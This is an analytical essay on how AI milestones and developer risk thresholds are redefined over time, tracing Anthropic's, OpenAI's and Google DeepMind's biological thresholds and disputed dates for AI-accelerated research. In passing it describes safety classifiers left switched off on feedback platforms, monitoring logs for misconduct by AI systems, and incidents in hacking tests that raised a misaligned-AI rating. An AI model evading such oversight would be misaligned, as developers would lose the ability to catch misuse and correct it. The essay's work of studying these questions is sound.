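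Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel. By September 2026, Brockman could say much the same thing without contractual consequences. That may have made him more willing to say it, but Astra was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the timing is weak evidence of his motives.

Brockman did not give a firm date for AGI either. In an interview recorded before the launch, he said that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to Bu Shuqing, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remarks as a claim about history that may look obvious in retrospect, not as a measurement. Bauschard thinks the public evidence does not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI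 has kept that wording in its charter since at least March 2019, so people can still apply it to Astra later.

### A word changed by decree

On September 29, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order instructing federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The order did not change the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Researchers had long used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than any human at almost everything, but federal documents can now use the new term for systems as simple as a spam filter.

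The new usage differs from what happened to chess or AGI because it does not depend on what any machine has achieved, but it could mislead later readers in a similar way. A historian who searches government files for the first superintelligence in use will find plenty of examples from the autumn of 2026, and could conclude that officials believed machines had surpassed humanity that September. A careful historian can correct for the order because it has a date and a text, but gradual changes in how people use a word are much harder to account for.

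### Is it dishonest to move the line?

Scientific American quotes the view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, and that we deny it only because we raise the standard whenever machines improve. Hofstadter has suggested that when a machine acquires an ability that seemed uniquely human, people reclassify the ability as mechanical so they can keep seeing humans as special.

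If people discount every AI success after it happens, they are protecting a conclusion from evidence. The habit could also be dangerous, because a government that promised to act "when AI reaches human level" would never have to if officials kept redefining human level as whatever machines still couldn't do.

The reply is that chess and conversation were only proxies for intelligence, and that a machine passing a test by unexpected means may show that the test was a poor proxy. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that we often can't see why a goal was incomplete until someone reaches it. The essay compares this to self-driving cars, which engineers had to keep in their lanes before they could learn about the harder problems of real streets. The essay's author knew of nobody who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

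The proxy argument can be stated with likelihood ratios. In 1960, a reasonable person might have thought that a machine with general intelligence had an 80% chance of mastering chess, and a machine without it a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio would then be 80, so a machine's victory over the world champion would multiply the odds that it had general intelligence by 80. Then programmers showed that a fast search through possible moves was enough. The chance for a machine without general intelligence rose to about 80% as well, so the ratio fell to about 1 and winning at chess stopped being evidence of general intelligence.

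Intelligence tests have the same weakness. They work on people because a person who is good at one kind of question tends to be good at others. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe described a program of about 960 lines that beat the average human score on some IQ tests. It could answer only a few common types of question, such as "which number comes next?"

People who say an AI passed a test "by other means" should have to show what those means were, because the claim is also a convenient excuse. People could do this for Deep Blue, because IBM's engineers had built its search themselves. *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, similarly attributes that model's success in a biology exam to shallow reasoning and an enormous store of knowledge. This argument was weaker, because nobody could point to the shallow reasoning inside GPT-4 as they could to Deep Blue's search.

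Calling an AI success narrow implies a prediction about what the machine will fail to do next. That prediction held for Deep Blue, which never did anything but play chess. The essay noted that language models were succeeding at tasks a qualified person could finish in minutes, and warned against assuming that they would soon manage long, open-ended work. By February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing a 12-hour task. Developers had added new kinds of training by then, and the essay was mainly sceptical about making the existing kind of model larger, so the estimate doesn't refute the essay. Still, the successes of 2023 were a better sign of later abilities than Deep Blue's victory had been.

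The charge of dishonesty also assumes that somebody moved a line everyone had agreed on. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that no such agreement existed. They say common use of the term "AGI" creates an "illusion of consensus", and they list eight things researchers have meant by generality, from handling many tasks to handling many kinds of data. When a journalist quotes an optimist from 2005 and a sceptic from 2026, each may have held their position all along. Showing that someone moved the line requires comparing what the same person or organisation said before and after the milestone was reached.

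### When a new definition is legitimate

A changed definition is more likely to reflect learning than evasion if the people who changed it stated their reason and would have accepted that reason before they knew the result.

The second question is open to hindsight bias because it asks people to imagine what they would have thought without knowing the outcome, and Fischhoff's students did this badly. The best evidence is therefore a text written before the result, in which someone gives the reason. If there is none, one can check whether the reason follows from principles the person had already stated.

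People had fairly good grounds for no longer treating chess skill as a sign of general intelligence. Hofstadter gave his reason in public, and Shannon had raised the possibility of narrowing the idea of thinking 47 years before Deep Blue won. Most people in 1979 would probably have agreed that a machine that could only search chess positions wasn't generally intelligent. But Hofstadter did not expect such a machine to beat everyone, so he was right to present his later view as a change of mind.

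Whether someone can consistently dismiss the 2025 Turing test result depends on what they thought of the test beforehand. A follower of Searle could dismiss it without changing their view, but someone who treated the test as decisive until a machine passed it, and only then called conversation superficial, would need to explain the change.

The $100 billion test was understandable as a way for two companies to settle their rights. But hardly anyone who used the term AGI in 2018 would have defined it by profit, so the test was legitimate only as a contract term. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did give reasons for calling the models of 2023 AGI, and generality had been part of the idea from the start. Gubrud's description required much more, however, including the ability to replace people in nearly any industrial operation. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", which is fair, but others can't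 check whether Astra meets a fuzzy definition.

The criterion is useful for deciding whether an earlier claim still counts. If a forecaster wrote in 2019 that AGI was decades away and defined it by the charter, we should judge the forecast by the charter, even if everyone has since found a better definition. The criterion doesn't show which definition is best, because a company might honestly explain a bad change, and someone might have reached a good definition by cheating.

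### Describing the past in later terms

Historians often describe events in words that nobody could have used at the time. In *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything as it happens, including what people are thinking, and writes it all down. The chronicle would still lack sentences that historians need. In 1618 the Chronicler could record that rebels in Prague threw officials out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the fighting would last. Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for those that describe one event by referring to later ones.

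The sentence "the first dangerous model was released in year X" is not a narrative sentence if "dangerous" means that the model could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. It then refers only to what the model could do and to the models that came before it, so the Chronicler could write it in year X. But people may also mean that the serious attacks began with that model. In that case the sentence refers to the later attacks, so nobody could have known it was true before they happened.

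The philosophy paper *What did Danto show?* distinguishes a lack of later events from a lack of later concepts. In 1831 Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and missed the scored rocks and perched boulders all around him, because he had not yet learned to see them as the work of glaciers. Similarly, a model released before anyone had thought of a particular danger might already have had the ability that made it dangerous.

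The paper also mentions descriptions that nobody could establish until a new technique was developed, which the philosopher Louis Mink listed as a separate type. His example is the statement that Richard II died of a coronary embolism, which no medieval doctor could have established. This type is the closest match to an AI ability that nobody yet knows how to elicit.

These reasons for failing to call a model dangerous in year X have different consequences for blame. If the claim that the model was dangerous depends on later attacks, no testing in year X could have established it, and it's unfair to say the developer should have. If the developer lacked a concept or a technique, it matters whether other people already had it and whether a competent team would have found it. *What did Danto show?* concludes that Danto's cases have little practical importance, because everyone knows that some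 explanations must wait. Scientists planning their research may know this, but people assigning blame after a disaster can easily forget it.

Ian Hacking went further in *Rewriting the Soul* (1995), arguing that when a later generation applies a new description to an old action, there may be no fact about whether the description was true of the action at the time. He started from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that an action is intentional only under certain descriptions. For example, a man who pumps water into a house without knowing it is poisoned pumps it intentionally but does not intentionally poison anyone. Hacking added that the available descriptions change over time.

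British firing squads shot about 300 soldiers for desertion, cowardice and similar offences during the First World War. Many people now believe that some of them had post-traumatic stress disorder, a diagnosis that psychiatrists adopted in 1980. On Hacking's view, better records may not settle whether such a man deserted or fell ill, because nobody at the time could have understood his actions as "acting from post-traumatic stress". A critic can answer that the man's symptoms were real whatever people called them. Hacking partly agrees, but he thinks that our categories often affect people, though they don't affect microbes or acids.

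His claim therefore has little effect on the model in our sentence. Once we specify how much elicitation to allow, there is a fact about whether it could help a novice make a weapon in year X. But releasing it was a human action. If "dangerous model" was not yet a category, there may be no fact about whether the staff chose to release a dangerous model, even though they certainly chose to release that model. This weakens an accusation that they were reckless, though it does not make the model any safer.

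A developer could abuse this defence by arguing that its own policy did not yet contain the word. But the idea of a model too dangerous to release existed by 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive and abusive text. The date of the first dangerous model also depends heavily on the definition. A reader who follows the headlines of the time could date it to 2019, while one who applies the biological and cyber thresholds of 2026 would choose a much later date.

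### How relabelling and hindsight bias combine

Relabelling changes what a statement means and is distinct from hindsight bias, which changes how likely an event seems to have been. The students in Fischhoff's study exaggerated how probable a British victory had been without redefining victory. Someone can also remember an old forecast perfectly and make it look right by changing what one of its words means.

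A hypothetical forecaster might have said in 2020 that there was a 10% chance that a machine would "converse like a human" by 2026, meaning that it would fool judges half the time in five-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 did this in 2025. If she now says that conversing like a human requires real understanding, she has redefined the milestone, and her 10% looks wise because the event, as she now defines it, hasn't happened. If she accepts that it happened but remembers having said 40%, that is hindsight bias. Either way, she avoids being surprised and sees no reason to change how she forecasts.

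She could also make both mistakes at once by saying that fooling judges for five minutes was always an easy trick, that anyone could see it coming, and that real conversation is still far off. The relabelling may then strengthen the bias. Roese and Vohs found that people see an outcome as more inevitable when they have a good explanation for it, and "it was only a trick" is a good explanation. The same thing can happen with chess. Someone who knows that search was enough may think Deep Blue's victory only required waiting for faster computers, but Hofstadter was well informed and guessed otherwise in 1979.

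Relabeling past models as having reached a milestone can combine with hindsight bias to make developers look worse. A critic who decides in 2026 that the models of 2023 were already AGI has moved the milestone back three years. The critic may then reread warnings from 2022 and conclude that they clearly pointed to it, although those warnings were about a different milestone, which many readers at the time had good reason to think was far away.

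No experiment seems to have measured both relabelling and hindsight bias in judgments about AI, but a researcher could separate them by showing people the milestone's original definition. People who had only relabelled the milestone should then agree that it had been reached, while those with hindsight bias should still overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand.

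## How developers have rewritten their own thresholds

Developers publish capability thresholds in dated versions, so changes to them are easier to trace than changes in what people count as "intelligence," which once included chess. Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. It reworded the biological threshold in several of them, so whether a model has crossed that threshold can depend on which version is applied.

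### Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required ASL-3 protections for a model if access to it would "substantially increase the risk" of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic measured the increase against what people could already find in search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the comparison so that a rival's dangerous model could not excuse its own. A model counted as having a dangerous capability if extra work costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring that capability out.

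Version 1.0 had no separate threshold for biology. Anthropic added one in version 2.0, in October 2024, for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The new threshold was clearer about who would get the help. But Anthropic also replaced the 1% limit with a general requirement to match the efforts of realistic attackers, which made it harder to say how much elicitation should count.

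In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold to version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for models that could "substantially uplift" a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Under its working definition, a model would meet the threshold if it could help a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to matching a world-class state programme.

In February 2026, Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. It limited the lower threshold to weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" and rewrote the higher one to cover new kinds of weapon. A model would now cross the higher threshold if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

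That wording lasted three months. Anthropic revised the higher threshold again in version 3.3, on May 26, 2026, and kept the revision in version 3.4. A model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, meaning that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could use it to do a job that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The threshold therefore requires more help from the model than before, but a less destructive weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) mentions only the first change.

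### One model under every version

Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the version of a threshold matters. Anthropic's announcement dates the model's launch to June 9, 2026, two weeks after the company revised the higher threshold. Only invited organisations can use Mythos 5, while the public gets Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights and broader safeguards.

According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded in the system card that Mythos 5 met the lower threshold but not the higher one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also judged, in its August 2026 risk report, that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new wording. The table applies these findings to each version.

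| Version | Wording | Is Mythos 5 over the line? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Substantially increase the risk" of catastrophic misuse | Almost certainly |
| 2.0 to 2.2, lower threshold | "Significantly help" people with basic training | Yes |
| 2.1 and 2.2, higher threshold | "Substantially uplift" a state programme | Unclear |
| 3.0 to 3.4, lower threshold | As in 2.0, but only for weapons with catastrophic potential | Yes |
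| 3.0 to 3.2, higher threshold | "Significantly help threat actors" cause damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | Possibly |
| 3.3 and 3.4, higher threshold | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts | No |

The answers for versions 1.0 and 2.0 follow from the current lower threshold, because a model that can significantly help a science graduate make a catastrophic weapon also raises the risk above that already posed by search engines and textbooks.

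Anthropic's statement that its models may give significant uplift nearly repeats the February 2026 wording of the higher threshold, although it is unclear whether the statement covers weapons far worse than COVID-19. Using the same test results, someone could therefore conclude under version 3.2 that a model may have first crossed the higher threshold in June 2026, and under version 3.3 that no model has crossed it yet.

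### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies have since rewritten their biological thresholds.

Under the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reached the High level if it could help someone with basic training create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat, or help an expert develop a new one. In April 2025 OpenAI limited High to helping novices create known biological or chemical threats. Helping experts now counts only towards the Critical level, and only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model that could only help experts develop less dangerous new threats would have been High in 2023 but is below High under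 the 2025 version.

Google DeepMind began with one capability level for helping amateurs develop known biological threats and another for helping experts develop new ones. In February 2025 it replaced both with a single level for helping actors with few resources cause mass casualties. That September it extended the level to moderately resourced actors and defined it by the additional harm expected in a set of reference scenarios. The revised level also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic and OpenAI have removed from their own thresholds.

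All three companies kept a threshold for help to people with little expertise, but at some point narrowed or removed one for help to experts. One likely reason is that a model useful to biologists will also be useful to the few with bad intentions, so nearly every good scientific model would cross a low threshold for expert help. A less charitable explanation is that the companies want to sell those models.

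### Acting as though a model has crossed

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. If it couldn't, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. In a footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic warned that there might be a long period when it could not rule out the risk, even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold. Seven weeks later, it gave this reason for the precaution it took when releasing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had therefore published its reasoning before it had to make the decision.

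A precautionary declaration of this kind means only that testers could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Suppose a company skips the extra safeguards only when it is at least 95% sure that a model is below the threshold. It tests ten models, and each has a 30% chance of being over. All ten get the safeguards, but on average only three are over the threshold, so a later reader who treats every declaration as a crossing will count an average of seven too many.

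Readers can easily mistake the activation of safeguards for a finding that a model is dangerous, partly because a model gets the same protections whether its developer has measured a dangerous ability or has been unable to rule one out. The changing meaning of "ASL-3" adds to the confusion. In 2023 Anthropic used the term mainly for a set of safeguards but also, informally, for a model that needed them. Since version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, it has officially meant only the safeguards. Someone who learned the term from the first version could read "Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4" as a finding about what Opus 4 can do.

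*CB Threat Models*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes that model as having "likely crossed" the lower threshold. A stronger model's abilities in 2026 are poor evidence of what Opus 4 could do in 2025, so anyone who concludes from this that Opus 4 had already crossed the threshold, and that Anthropic hadn't admitted it, is backdating the crossing.

Even accounts of the same summer differ. According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that it was acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significantly helping people obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. But gentic.news reported that Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 "met" the lower threshold. Gentic.news may have simplified, or Anthropic may have been more definite in the system card than in the risk report. Whether a historian recorded a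 measured crossing or a precaution would depend on which account they used.

Anthropic may never be able to replace these precautions with firm findings. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so those tests can't settle whether the models have crossed the threshold. Anthropic also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, and few people then have much reason to pay for another trial of the old model.

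Anthropic treats doubt about the higher threshold differently, concluding that its models had not crossed it while admitting to substantial uncertainty. gentic.news argues that this approach is biased towards "not crossed", because evidence of a crossing is hard to get, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels. Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds, which reduces the bias's effect on safety. But the bias still matters for the historical record, because "not crossed" implies that somebody measured the ability and found it missing.

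### The risk rating that Anthropic corrected

Anthropic's August report also corrects the company's February risk report. The protections Anthropic introduced in May 2025 depend on classifiers, programs that watch conversations and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where outside workers rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these workers, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

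The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. The Next Web explains that this setting turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from people Anthropic had asked to try to misuse the models. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

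In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapon as "very low". In its August report, it said the risk in February had actually been "low", because the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also raised its rating for misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" in August, but that was a new rating for a new period, prompted mainly by incidents in hacking tests, rather than a correction of the earlier one.

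This is a legitimate use of later information, because the information concerns whether the classifiers were running in February. Anthropic also avoided outcome bias, since it raised its risk estimate despite finding no evidence of harm. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) takes the same view, calling the gap "not a minor incident regardless of outcome". Because Anthropic stated both ratings and the reason for the change, readers can still see what it believed in February.

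The correction leaves open whether the February rating was careless. That depends on whether a competent team would have listed the feedback platforms as places where people could misuse a model, and then checked them. Ordinary monitoring would have shown nothing wrong, because the setting had also turned off the alerts. But anyone who went through the numbers might have found it odd that a platform with millions of exchanges had no alerts at all.

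Anthropic concluded that it probably has other gaps like this one that it doesn't know about. The episode also changes what one can infer from the Opus 4 decision, because the stronger protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025 did not cover everyone using its models.

### Do the lines move when models get close?

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects any leading developer to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore the crossing, if its model technically crosses the threshold but seems harmless. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when a crossing seems like it "should not count".

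Critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's changes. On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic reduced what its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Two weeks before launching Mythos 5, Anthropic made the higher biological threshold stricter about expert help. In 2024, it had also downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, to a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards.

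Anthropic had a motive to find that Mythos 5 did not put it over the higher threshold. Its policy recommends that developers over that threshold have security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and Anthropic would have had to discuss publicly whether it met that standard. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's current protections are not meant to stop state attackers who use new methods, and Anthropic believes no leading developer can do so. But the motive was weaker than a year earlier, because version 3.0 of the policy had turned such standards into recommendations for the industry that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

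Developers reply that their first definitions were crude. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that fixed capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Hindsight could affect that recollection, but it can be checked against the company's 2023 policy. There Anthropic acknowledged "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of its biological and cyber testing, so it did expect trouble. Yet its plan relied on stopping at models that "just barely pass" a test whose threshold was set slightly below the real danger, which would require much more precise measurement than anyone has achieved. The recollection seems fair, though it gives Anthropic a little too much credit for what it learned later.

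The timing of a company's explanation also matters. Anthropic announced some changes in advance. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it predicted that its sketches of the higher safety levels would "bear little resemblance to the final version", and it set out a procedure for replacing tests that proved too cautious. In version 2.0 it said it was working on further thresholds, and it added the one for state programmes five months later.

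Anthropic explained most other changes when it made them. The changelog for version 2.0 gives a reason for nearly every item, including that tests fixed in advance "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". The explanations for the biological thresholds have since become less detailed. Anthropic said it made the May 2026 revision "to better track the threat model of concern", but did not describe what had been wrong with the old wording. Neither the changelog nor the post accompanying version 3.0 gives a reason for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons.

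Developers gave some explanations only afterwards. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy test without first updating its policy, although the policy could be read as requiring that update. These lapses were small, but nobody outside the company would have known about them without the disclosure. The correction to the February 2026 risk rating is another example of an explanation that came afterwards.

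Some outside experts think frequent revision is better than the alternative. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI's analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The revision of May 2026 is the hardest to judge. The timing looks bad, and one vague line is a poor explanation for a change that may have decided the verdict on Mythos 5. But when Anthropic first wrote a higher threshold in March 2025, more than a year before it launched Mythos 5, it already had in mind a model that would let ordinary PhD biologists perform like a world-class team. That is much closer to "functionally substitute" than to "significantly help". A redefinition is legitimate if people would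 have accepted the reason for it before they knew the result, and the new wording meets that test fairly well. Anthropic could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing a verdict on Mythos 5 under both wordings at launch. It came close two months later, when it acknowledged in the August report that its models might give significant uplift and still fall below the new line.

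## A disputed date: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's biological thresholds concern what a single model can do, but the company can also cross its threshold for automated research through a change in its own pace. In a system card dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the research threshold. The next day it told investors that the company had. Both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. But they don't settle when the company crossed the threshold, and people can argue for several dates from October 2025 onwards.

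### Two years' progress in one

Under the wording in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace its research staff. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing this. The dispute over dates is about the other condition, "dramatic acceleration".

For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate, which means as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Finally, it must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will bring even greater acceleration.

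To meet the threshold, Anthropic has to double both the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Suppose an index of capabilities used to rise by 10 points a year, but would now rise by only 5 without AI because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI keeps the index rising by 10, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than before. Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to make clear that this would not count. It wants to detect when AI starts to speed up its own improvement, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

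Doubling every researcher's output would fall well short of doubling the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, two years' progress in one is an 81-fold gain. If computing power only triples, as in a normal year, the efficiency of the company's methods has to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years' worth (3 × 3 × 3). Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so tripling the pace of discovery would take about nine times the labour. On the same assumption, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by about a fifth.

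The words "or expect" let Anthropic act before a doubling appears in its measurements. Its plans for a company over the threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development, using AI to search those logs for misconduct by people or AI systems, and doing ambitious security research. These measures would take time to put in place, so a company that waited for proof might have them ready too late.

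### The record from February to November

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

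METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It changed its mind because of evidence that emerged after the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This is a sound use of later information because METR revised its view of the risk without excusing the February argument.

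In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* publicly reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat until 2025, when it began to rise as Claude started running code itself. It rose more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic warned that the figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

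Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed on August 14 and covered the company's models up to July 15. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). It was fairly confident that the speed-up during 2025 had come from other causes, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was also "less confident in this assessment" than before. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests built from individual tasks had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to show further improvement.

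Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But according to Brinsa, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR, which had read the private version, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". From one of the indicators in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year at Anthropic would bring 23.6 months of normal progress instead of the 24 that the threshold requires, a difference far too small to measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two",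 which seems right.

However, METR did not conclude that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Quoting the word "plausible" without mentioning this makes METR sound surer than it was.

On the same day, METR published a broader study of the company's pace. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure was roughly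 as likely to be above 2 as below it.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

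METR's comparison period also differs from the baseline in Anthropic's policy, which excludes significant help from AI. Claude was already running code for Anthropic's engineers during 2025. If that help was significant, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true acceleration would be greater than 1.9. The true acceleration would be less than 1.9 if Anthropic's fastest period without significant AI help was faster than the average for those nineteen months.

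Anthropic's two November statements came within a week of METR's. In the system card, Anthropic called its judgment that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold "uncertain" and promised to publish more about trends in acceleration. In its November 10 investor filing, it said it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

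### Three versions of a warning to investors

The filing was the third version of a document that Anthropic had to submit before selling shares to the public. American companies must describe the risks that investors face, and Zinner compares Anthropic's descriptions of the risk of noticing an acceleration too late.

Anthropic warned in its original *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its rate of development until afterwards. On November 2, it added that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until after it had occurred. In that version, it also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic kept the admission about the past, announced its determination, and removed the sentence "We have not designated any of our current models as exceeding this threshold".

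The October version said that Anthropic might recognise an acceleration late. The version a week later said that this had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers may have insisted on the change, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as merely possible when it has already happened. The change therefore doesn't show that Anthropic discovered this during that week.

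The passages Zinner quotes do not identify the acceleration that Anthropic missed. The most likely candidate is the one that began in late 2025. If so, the admission counts against the view that Anthropic must have recognised the change as it happened. But it also gives the company less excuse next time, because a developer that knows it tends to notice late should allow a wider margin.

### Why evidence of acceleration comes late

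Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence about acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators", which are measures that show a change only after it has happened. Benchmark scores lag because they measure finished models, and the research behind a model may have happened months before anyone could test it.

Calculating a rate adds a further delay. If Anthropic's pace had doubled overnight on October 1, 2025, from 10 index points a year to 20, an analyst who regularly compared the previous twelve months' gain with the old rate would have found the results in the table.

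| Date of the analysis | Points gained in the previous year | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| April 1, 2026 | 15 | 1.5 |
| July 1, 2026 | 17.5 | 1.75 |
| October 1, 2026 | 20 | 2 |

Even with perfect data, this method takes a year to show a doubling that happened in a day. The analyst could look at only the last three months, but a developer releases few models in that time, and one unusually good model would look much like a new trend.

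In May, METR had urged Anthropic to report more leading indicators, which change earlier. Staff surveys and counts of merged code can change within weeks, but they are less direct measures of what the threshold is about. An eightfold rise in merged code shows that engineers work differently, but nobody knows exactly how much faster the models improve as a result. Cotra reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, but METR's objections to the February survey apply to such estimates too.

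With several more years of data, a chart might show a clear bend at October 2025. A later reader could easily assume the bend was already visible that Christmas, when the chart would have included less than three months of data after it.

### The candidate dates

| Date | Evidence that Anthropic crossed the threshold then | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | METR later estimated that progress had nearly doubled since then | Factors other than AI probably mattered more at first |
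| By July 15, 2026 | The private August report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and METR found a crossing plausible | Most of the researchers concerned leaned against it |
| By the end of October 2026 | METR put the pace at about double and most of the acceleration down to AI | Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the baseline was not quite the policy's |
| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic announced that it had determined the threshold was met | The expectation behind the announcement may have been older |
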